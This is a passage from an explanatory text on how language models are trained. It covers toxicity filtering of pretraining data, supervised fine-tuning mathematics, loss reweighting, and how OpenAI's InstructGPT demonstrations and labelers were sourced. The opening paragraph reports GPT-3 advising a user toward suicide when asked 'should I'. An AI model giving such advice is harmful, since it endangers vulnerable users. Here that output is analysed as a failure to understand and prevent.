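Several of GPT-3's other failures seem to reflect a lack of ability. It failed to keep track of a patient's 6 p.m. limit and offered a 7 p.m. appointment, could not add up the charges for two scans, and missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The advice on suicide is different because avoiding it required no difficult reasoning. A plausible explanation is that "I think you should" is a common reply to questions that begin "should I", and nothing in GPT-3's training marked this question as an exception. Chance may also have played a part, since Riera and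 colleagues found that the same input could produce two answers with opposite meanings at a high temperature.

### Separating the data, the objective and the prompt

The experiments above are most informative when they change only one factor. In the GPT-2 experiment, the two copies differed only in the documents used for further training, and one became much more toxic than the other, which points to the data. Abid and colleagues changed only the prompt, and the best adjectives reduced violent completions by more than two thirds. TruthfulQA comes closest to isolating the objective. The GPT-3 models it tested were trained on the same mix of text and got the same prompt, but the larger ones fit that text better and repeated more misconceptions.

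Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one model on an ordinary web collection and another on the same collection without any document that Perspective scored above 0.05 for toxicity. On toxic documents, the first model had a loss of 2.62 per token and the second 3.52. Because pretraining aims to minimize this loss, the second model was worse by that standard for being less able to predict abusive text.

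A prompt can only bring out what the model learned from its training text. Removing harmful text before training should therefore help with every prompt, without anyone having to write demonstrations.

### Filtering the training text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested this remedy with models of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, after removing documents that scored above a Perspective cutoff, and they tried three cutoffs. The middle columns below give the share of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The last two columns give the loss per token on the least and most toxic documents.

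| Documents removed | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

On these numbers, the mildest filter seems worthwhile, since it cuts toxicity considerably and hardly affects the prediction of ordinary text. The strictest filter doesn't seem worthwhile, because the model trained with it predicted text overall about as well as an unfiltered model with a third of the parameters, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

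The averages don't show how the effect of filtering differed between groups. Filtering raised the loss more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap. Only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English before this filtering.

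The same bias distorts measurements of how well detoxification works. Welbl and colleagues had people check the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, and they judged most of those from strongly detoxified models not toxic. Of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective counted as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The table may therefore overstate the filtered models' toxicity, and lowering their scores further might mostly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

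Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced this problem to the toxicity labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments or steered its output away from text that a classifier labeled toxic, rather than filtering pretraining data. On harmless tweets, one steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned English but by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minorities. Annotators often mislabel African American English as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the group names with toxicity. Any filter that relies on such a classifier will have the same fault, which fits Welbl and colleagues' results.

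Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) filtered training data with a language model instead of Perspective in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They wrote short hateful statements and used the model to calculate how likely each one was to follow a given document. If a racist slogan would fit naturally after a page, the page probably expresses similar views. They removed the highest-scoring documents, which made up 3.7% of what remained after a banned-word filter. Models trained on the rest had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on everything, but did slightly worse on two standard tests.

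But this filter was imprecise. In a sample of the documents it proposed to remove, evaluators judged only 9.4% harmful and 83.2% harmless. Another 5.9% discussed hateful views or argued against them. The filter kept a very large collection of documents, of which 0.66% were harmful.

None of these filters is designed to catch ordinary misconceptions. A page can claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis without containing any insults, and nobody had a classifier that could check hundreds of millions of documents for truth. Choosing better sources, as Gopher's developers did, partly makes up for this. Filtering also doesn't fix the failure on the frog prompt, since a list of writing exercises is clean text. And filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it couldn't help with GPT-3, which was already trained.

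More recent experiments with filtering training data have had mixed results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the targeted knowledge, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. But the researchers also examined another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones.

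O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data removes knowledge more easily than tendencies. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any part of its training data. They present this as speculation, but it fits the older results well. Even with the strictest filter in the table above, the model wrote something toxic after 41% of the toxic prompts.

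Some toxic text in the training data may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic data made the base model more toxic, but it also gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. After this suppression, the models that had seen toxic text offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. If this holds for larger models, a developer who plans to correct a model after training should not try to remove every toxic document beforehand.

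Other researchers rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful documents to explain why the content is harmful and to preserve historical and scientific information. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rephrase toxic passages while keeping most of their meaning.

Developers can also combine filtering with later training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the pretrained model on the principles it should follow. They trained the final model to combine that copy's behaviour with the abilities of another.

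## How does training on demonstrations change a model?

Unlike filtering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on a finished base model. It keeps the pretraining loss, but not every token counts towards it.

### One training step

The developer first joins a prompt and its response into a single text, with markers between the parts. Chat models use a fixed layout called a *chat template*, in which one special token opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and a third ends a turn. These tokens rarely occur in ordinary web text, so fine-tuning can make them signal only that an assistant's reply comes next. When someone uses the finished model, the software puts their message into the same template and adds the token that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text, as a base model would, but the most likely continuation is now a reply.

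The model processes the whole text at once and gives a probability for each next token. At every position it gets the labeler's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. The loss for one demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response. Developers often divide by the number of response tokens to get an average, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*.

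Developers usually leave the prompt out of this sum by *masking* its tokens, which means that the model processes them but its predictions of them don't affect the loss. In OpenAI's data, according to Ouyang and colleagues, the prompts that labelers wrote averaged 437 tokens and the responses to them only 38. Without masking, 92% of the scored tokens in such data would train the model to write requests, which users supply anyway. The loss does include the marker that ends the response, so the model also learns when to stop.

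The training software then calculates the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The software usually averages the loss over a small batch of demonstrations before each update. An *epoch* is one pass through all the demonstrations.

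### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Peru." and the labeler's response is "Lima." The response has three tokens: "Lima", the full stop and the end marker. The probabilities in this example are invented. Before training, the model gives "Lima" a probability of only 0.02, because a line like this often appears in a list of quiz questions, where the next line is another question.

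| Response token | Probability before | Negative log | Upward push | Probability after | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| **Mean** | | **1.84** | | | **0.36** |

The upward push comes from the way a model computes probabilities. It gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the right token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is $p - 1$, so training pushes the score up in proportion to $1 - p$. "Lima" therefore gets 0.98 of a total push of 2.08, or 47%. A token that the model already predicted with near certainty would get almost none. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient for this loss and others.

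Training also pushes every other token's score down, in proportion to that token's probability. If "Name" had a probability of 0.30 as the start of another quiz question, its score would be pushed down by 0.30, while the score of a token with probability 0.001 would barely move. The downward pushes also add up to 0.98. So the update mainly takes probability away from whatever the base model would most likely have written instead of an answer.

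### How the change reaches other requests

A model has no separate entry for each prompt. The same parameters produce its predictions for all of them, so an update for one prompt changes the predictions for others. The last step of the computation shows this most simply. There, a token's score is the product of a vector $w$ for that token and a vector $h(x)$ that represents the text so far. One update on prompt $x$ adds $\eta(1-p)\,h(x)$ to the vector for the right token. For another prompt $x'$, that token's score then changes by

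$$\eta\,(1-p)\;h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

A demonstration's effect on another prompt is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly. On its own, the Peru demonstration would therefore also make "Lima" more likely after "Name the capital of Chile.", where it is wrong. A demonstration about Chile corrects this by making "Santiago" more likely and "Lima" less likely. Over thousands of varied demonstrations, the changes that favor particular answers partly cancel out on other prompts, while the changes that the demonstrations share add up, making the model more likely to respond and less likely to continue the list.

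Real training changes the earlier layers too, although *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that the largest shifts in a small model's internal features were in later layers. The simple picture still fits what Ouyang and colleagues observed. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of their data was in English. But InstructGPT also had RLHF, so demonstrations may deserve only part of the credit.

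### OpenAI's settings and the 16 epochs

Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter SFT model for 16 epochs, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate that gradually fell from 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ to a tenth of that value. They used dropout of 0.2, which sets a random fifth of certain values inside the network to zero at each training step, making it harder for the model to memorize examples. With about 12,700 training prompts, an epoch took roughly 1,600 updates and the whole run about 25,000. Based on the average lengths they report, the responses totaled only about 550,000 tokens, compared with the 300 billion on which GPT-3 had trained.

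The validation loss, measured on demonstrations held back from training, got worse after the first epoch, which normally means that a model has begun to memorize its training examples. But with more epochs, the responses kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from people. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final SFT models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. An earlier OpenAI project on summarizing books had found the same kind of overfitting.

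A likely explanation is that the validation loss measures how well a model predicts one labeler's exact words, while human judges see only what the model writes. Suppose a held-out prompt has two equally good opening words, and labelers use each half the time. Early in training, the model gives each word a probability of 0.45 and leaves 0.10 for bad openings. Its average loss on the opening is 0.80. Later, it gives one good word 0.98, the other 0.01 and bad openings 0.01. The average loss nearly triples, to 2.31, because the model gave a probability of only 0.01 to the word that labelers choose half the time. This overconfidence about wording doesn't hurt someone who reads a single response, and the model now opens well 99% of the time instead of 90%, so people should like its responses more.

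OpenAI began RLHF from separately trained models, not from these SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues trained those starting models for only 2 epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data, which they found helped the later reinforcement learning. Their comparison of the SFT model with InstructGPT is therefore not a comparison of one model before and after RLHF, because InstructGPT's starting point had gone through the demonstrations far fewer times.

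### What the loss leaves out

SFT weights every response token equally, whether it carries the answer or reflects style. Li, He and colleagues point out that one demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting habits and the occasional error. Training pushes the model hardest on the tokens it found least likely, which may contain something it needs to learn or a labeler's mistake. If the labeler had misspelled "Lima", training would have pushed the model just as strongly towards the misspelling.

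Demonstrations also don't show the model which answers are bad. Suppose that "Santiago" and "Peru's" each had a probability of 0.01 as the first word of the response. "Santiago" is wrong, while "Peru's" could begin a good sentence, but training pushes both down by the same 0.01. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the case in which every example has a reward of +1, and notes that the lack of negative examples keeps a model close to its data.

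The model also has to cover all the ways in which labelers write, because the loss on a response grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero. If nine labelers in ten check their facts, one guesses, and nothing in the prompt shows who will answer, the model with the lowest loss will guess in a tenth of its responses. A model that always imitated the nine careful labelers would have infinite loss, even though most users would prefer it.

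### Compounding errors

During training, the model predicts each token of a response from earlier tokens written by a person. In use, it continues from its own tokens, some of which may be wrong. A labeler's solution to an arithmetic problem doesn't normally contain a wrong figure, so the model gets no practice in continuing after one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. They were studying programs that learn to act by copying an expert, with a racing game and a Mario game as tests. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the result as follows in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

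$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the copy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The copy's error rate $\epsilon$ is how often it departs from the expert in situations the expert encounters.

The chance that the copy departs from the expert at least once in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, it may be in situations that the expert never encountered, where a low $\epsilon$ guarantees nothing. In the worst case, every step carries a penalty of 1, for a total of $T$. Multiplying this total by the chance of departing gives $T^2\epsilon$.

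For a language model, each token is a step. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, the bound allows up to 10 extra wrong tokens in a 100-token response and up to 1,000, or every token, in a 1,000-token response. If one error did not make later errors more likely, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross and colleagues say that this quadratic growth can occur, and cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. The formula fits a sequence in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the formula gives an expected 4.7 mistakes.

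Mistakes in most text are easier to recover from. An odd word in a story need not spoil the next sentence, though a wrong figure can ruin a calculation. Ross and colleagues give a second bound for cases where recovery is possible. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length $T$. However, $\epsilon$ must here be the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches.

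In DAgger, their method for lowering that error rate, the copy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the copy is trained again with those answers added to the data. With a language model, labelers would have to continue responses that the model had already got partly wrong, and do so again after every round of training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more favourable theoretical result for plain imitation than earlier work. It assumes the logarithmic loss that SFT uses and a model that can match the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the model's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with length. If the expert's behaviour varies, as labelers' behaviour does, the shortfall could still grow quadratically.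 In the paper's small text-generation experiments, length mostly made little difference.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption of an exact match and proved that error amplification then grows at least in proportion to length for any next-token objective. Compounding errors should therefore be less of a problem for a model that can imitate its labelers closely, but this result gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

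Learning from rankings avoids several of these limits. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $r$ is its score, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The loss includes the worse response, the score covers the whole response, and the outputs contain mistakes that models actually make. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) examined why reinforcement learning with a reward model can beat direct training on the same kind of data. They found most support for the idea that, on some problems, judging a response is simpler than writing one. A reward model is then relatively easy to learn, and it narrows the search for a good way of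 responding.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Several researchers have recently described SFT itself as a kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote its gradient in that form:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

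The expectation is over responses $y$ sampled from the model, and $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the response matches the demonstration $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward would use the same formula without dividing by $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the worked example, the model would write the whole response with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004, or once in 250 attempts, so the formula multiplies the reward by 250.

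Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and overfitting to rare wording. Their algebra is right, but it makes the problem look worse than it is, because the factor of 250 exactly offsets the rarity of the response. The push on any token's score is $1-p$, which can never exceed 1. The comparison does show that SFT puts far more emphasis on unlikely tokens than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

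Qin and Springenberg (2025) showed in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on good examples maximizes a lower bound on what reinforcement learning would maximize. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives this bound using the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the model's probability of a good response divided by its probability under the source of the data. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average of $u$, while SFT raises the average of $\log u$.

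The two sides are equal at $u = 1$, but at $u = 10$ the right side is only 3.3. SFT therefore becomes a poorer substitute as the model moves away from its data, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes. Qin and Springenberg's variant, iw-SFT, tightens the bound by weighting each example by how much more probable it is under the current model than under a reference model. A model trained with iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

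A model may learn more from demonstrations than an all-or-nothing reward suggests. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring the reward an expert is pursuing. An SFT model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted these rewards and used them for further reinforcement learning, which produced models that outperformed the SFT models on tests of instruction following.

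### Reweighting the loss

Wu and colleagues' remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{sg}\big[p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means the software treats the weight as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The push on a token's score becomes $p(1-p)$. In the worked example, "Lima" now gets 0.02, the full stop 0.25 and the end marker 0.24, so the share going to "Lima" falls from 47% to 4%.

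This worked very well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

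On one of these tests, Olympiad Bench, SFT lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions asked by real people, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model that doesn't know a fact gives the right answer a low probability, so DFT mostly ignores the token from which the model could have learned the fact.

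Li, Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks, using a loss essentially equivalent to DFT. They measured the average token probability of the training responses before fine-tuning. In mathematics it was about 0.8, and the reweighted loss performed clearly better than the standard loss. In medical reasoning it was about 0.5, and the two losses performed about equally well. For an unfamiliar type of text puzzle it was about 0.01, and the standard loss performed better.

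In mathematics, they also tried excluding tokens with a probability below 0.2 from the standard loss. This change alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.7% to 38.2%, so the harm evidently came from the unlikely tokens. Using synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that DFT performed better than SFT when the data was too hard for the amount available, but had limited capacity to fit very complex data.

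For GPT-3, the standard loss was probably the better choice. A base model gives a low probability to the token that makes its output an answer instead of a continued list, like "Lima" in the example, so DFT would have hardly trained GPT-3 to produce it. The mathematics models in these experiments, by contrast, were already good at predicting worked solutions.

DFT also narrows what a model writes. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that, if every training step reached its optimum, DFT would end with all the probability on the token that is most common in the data at that point in the text. Suppose labelers use one word 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model starts with equal probabilities for both. SFT would settle at 60% and 40%. After ten ideal steps of DFT, the first word would have a probability of 98%. This would remove the guesses of a labeler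 who guesses one time in ten, but it would also remove good phrasings that are less common.

Hu and colleagues instead compute fixed token weights with a frozen copy of the original model, which is given both the prompt and the correct final answer. Tokens that make this answer easier to predict get more weight. In mathematics and programming, their method beat standard SFT in the main tests while keeping more variety than DFT.

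Li, He and colleagues point out that these weights, if they are not negative, can shrink or enlarge the push towards a labeler's token but can't turn it into a push away. They instead complete ordinary SFT, freeze the change it made to the model, and then train small gates that control how strongly to apply that change at each token and can also reverse it. On three models, this method scored 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points higher than DFT in mathematics. However, the gates learn only to make the model's predictions more certain, which can make errors worse where the model already leans towards a wrong answer.

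## How were the demonstrations written, and by whom?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate its demonstrations, good or bad, so the model's behavior depends heavily on who writes them and which prompts they respond to. OpenAI wanted prompts like those people would send to a model that follows instructions, but it had no such model yet, and customers rarely sent instructions to base GPT-3.

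### How OpenAI got its first prompts

Ouyang and colleagues got around this by having labelers write the prompts as well as the responses. They asked for three kinds:

- **Plain prompts.** The labeler made up any task, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot prompts.** The labeler wrote an instruction with several queries and responses, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative.
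- **Use-case prompts.** The labeler wrote a prompt for something that applicants on the API's waiting list wanted to do. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeler first turned them into vague task descriptions.

OpenAI trained its first instruction model on this material and released it on the API in January 2021. Customers could try the model in the Playground, a web page for testing models, and OpenAI collected the prompts they typed there. Each time users switched to an instruction model, they saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their prompts. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there.

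The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts, dropped prompts that began with the same long passage as another, and kept at most about 200 from any one customer. They also put all of each customer's prompts into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a model might have scored well on the tests just because it had trained on similar prompts from the same customer.

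### Size, language and length

Customers wrote 1,430 of the training prompts in the demonstration data, or 11%, and labelers wrote the other 11,295. OpenAI nonetheless described its labelers as writing demonstrations for prompts that customers had submitted. In the later steps, customers' prompts made up 80% of the training prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

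The 11,295 labeler prompts were also less varied than you might expect from their number, because OpenAI often built several from one instruction. For example, if a labeler wrote five tweets and gave the sentiment of each, OpenAI could make five training prompts by using each tweet in turn as the question and the other four as solved examples.

Since GPT-3 was already fairly good at prompts with solved examples, these probably taught it less than the bare instructions did.

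A language classifier labelled about 96% of OpenAI's prompts for all three training steps as English. Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more, since the classifier makes mistakes. The rest were in at least 20 other languages, including Spanish and Tibetan.

Most of the responses were very short. These figures include the demonstrations that OpenAI held back for validation:

| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Median prompt | Median response | Mean response | Longest quarter of responses |
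|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 12,845 | 324 tokens | 18 tokens | 38 tokens | 41 tokens or more |
| Customers | 1,533 | 67 tokens | 39 tokens | 88 tokens | 88 tokens or more |

A response of 18 tokens is about 13 English words. The resampled few-shot prompts explain much of this pattern, because their solved examples make them long, while the response may be a single word like "Positive".

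Responses this short could still teach GPT-3 to answer instead of continuing the request, to use roughly the expected form, and to stop. In the Peru example, the first word and the end marker got about three quarters of the total upward push, and even a short response has both. But a 13-word response can't show how to organize a report or work through a hard problem step by step. This may not have mattered much for some kinds of writing, such as stories. GPT-3 had seen plenty of stories in pretraining, so it mainly needed to learn to write one when asked.

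Some responses were also longer than the medians suggest. Among responses to the labelers' prompts, the shortest three quarters can't have averaged more than about 23 tokens, so the longest quarter must have supplied more than half of the total tokens. Customers' prompts accounted for 11% of the demonstrations but about 22% of the response tokens.

### The contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could talk to its members often. They selected these people with four screening tests:

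1. Candidates flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers measured how often a candidate's flags matched their own.
2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers rated each response from 1 to 7.
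4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it used this question to get a team with broad coverage.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These cutoffs were flexible, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice without seeing the candidates' names.

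The four tests seem better suited to choosing people who judge outputs than people who write good answers. Only the third involved writing, and none checked whether a candidate knew anything about science, law or programming. The tests also emphasized sensitive material, yet the labelers marked only 0.9% of the training prompts for demonstrations as containing sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of those for the reward model.

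Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Almost three quarters were under 35, and none were 65 or older. About 53% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's, and none had a doctorate.

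Of the 19 who responded, 17 agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly, and six found the work repetitive. Their satisfaction may not be typical of the whole team, since fewer than half responded and they were answering questions from the people they worked for.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider high for such a complex task. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team.

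These percentages are about judging outputs. Two labelers could agree on every ranking and still write quite different responses to the same prompt.

### Whose preferences did the model learn?

OpenAI's researchers gave the labelers written instructions, told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Labelers couldn't see how a customer would use the response, so they had to guess what whoever wrote the prompt wanted. They skipped prompts that were too unclear.

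The customers whose prompts influenced the model were an unusual group too. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks. But labelers wrote 89% of the training prompts for demonstrations, so labelers and researchers probably influenced the SFT model more than customers did.

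A few dozen contractors and a group of researchers at one company may be too narrow a group to decide how a widely used model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors clearly don't represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. OpenAI adds that training on English instructions biases the model towards the cultural values of English speakers. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeler, so it is harder to find the cases where people disagree. Even where disagreement is known, following the average labeler may be wrong. For instance, if a text mostly affects a minority group, that group's views might deserve more weight.

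Ouyang and colleagues responded partly with two experiments. In one, the second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. In the other, they divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

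This is decent evidence that the models had not just picked up the quirks of particular people. It is weak evidence about the wider public, because the second group came from the same two suppliers as the first. Both experiments also concern preferences between outputs, so they don't test whether other people would have written similar demonstrations.

They claimed only to have shown that a model can be aligned with a particular group for a particular purpose, not to have found the right people to learn from. They argued that no model can satisfy everyone at once, so developers might build models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. This seems right, but it leaves open who sets the default, which matters because most users never change defaults.

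### Academic datasets rewritten as instructions

In 2021, other researchers found a much cheaper source of instruction data. Their field already had hundreds of datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and judging whether a film review is positive. People had already supplied the inputs and correct answers, so only the instructions were missing.

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, reused guidelines that dataset creators had written for the crowdworkers who produced their data. They obtained the guidelines for nine datasets and split them into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or a wrong answer to a question. They rearranged each guideline into a fixed format with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. Preparing a task took 5 to 34 hours. The resulting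 dataset, Natural Instructions, has 193,000 input-output pairs.

They then trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an output's wording matches a reference answer. BART scored 32 with the instructions and 13 when trained and tested without them. Training on more tasks helped only if the model got the instructions. Models trained directly on each test task averaged 66, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

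GPT-3 scored 24 on the same test, and Mishra and colleagues stress that BART beat a model more than a thousand times its size. I would not put much weight on this comparison, given the paper's own numbers.

Without the bad examples in the instructions, GPT-3's score rose to 44, while BART's rose only to 35. The "GPT-3" tested was OpenAI's davinci-instruct, which, judging by its name, had already had some instruction tuning. The test was not zero-shot, because the instructions contained solved examples.

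In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google instead wrote new instructions for 62 public datasets. They wrote ten *templates* for each dataset, which are instructions with blanks for the data. A template for deciding whether one sentence follows from another might read "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. Software fills in the blanks for every pair of sentences in the dataset, so 620 templates produced over a million training examples. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion.

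Wei and colleagues used these examples to train a base model with 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN. To test it on unfamiliar types of task, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and left every dataset of the type being tested out of training. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, they picked the best template for each dataset using separate development data where available, which helped FLAN somewhat. The gain didn't come just from practising many tasks, because the model did much worse on new types of task when they trained it on the same data without written instructions.

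Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked the research community for templates. Thirty-six people at 24 institutions contributed, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The organizers encouraged unusual wording, such as a template in which the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. The resulting model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not been trained on. This result is stricter than FLAN's in one respect, because Webson and colleagues reported T0's median score across all the templates for a dataset rather than its best score.

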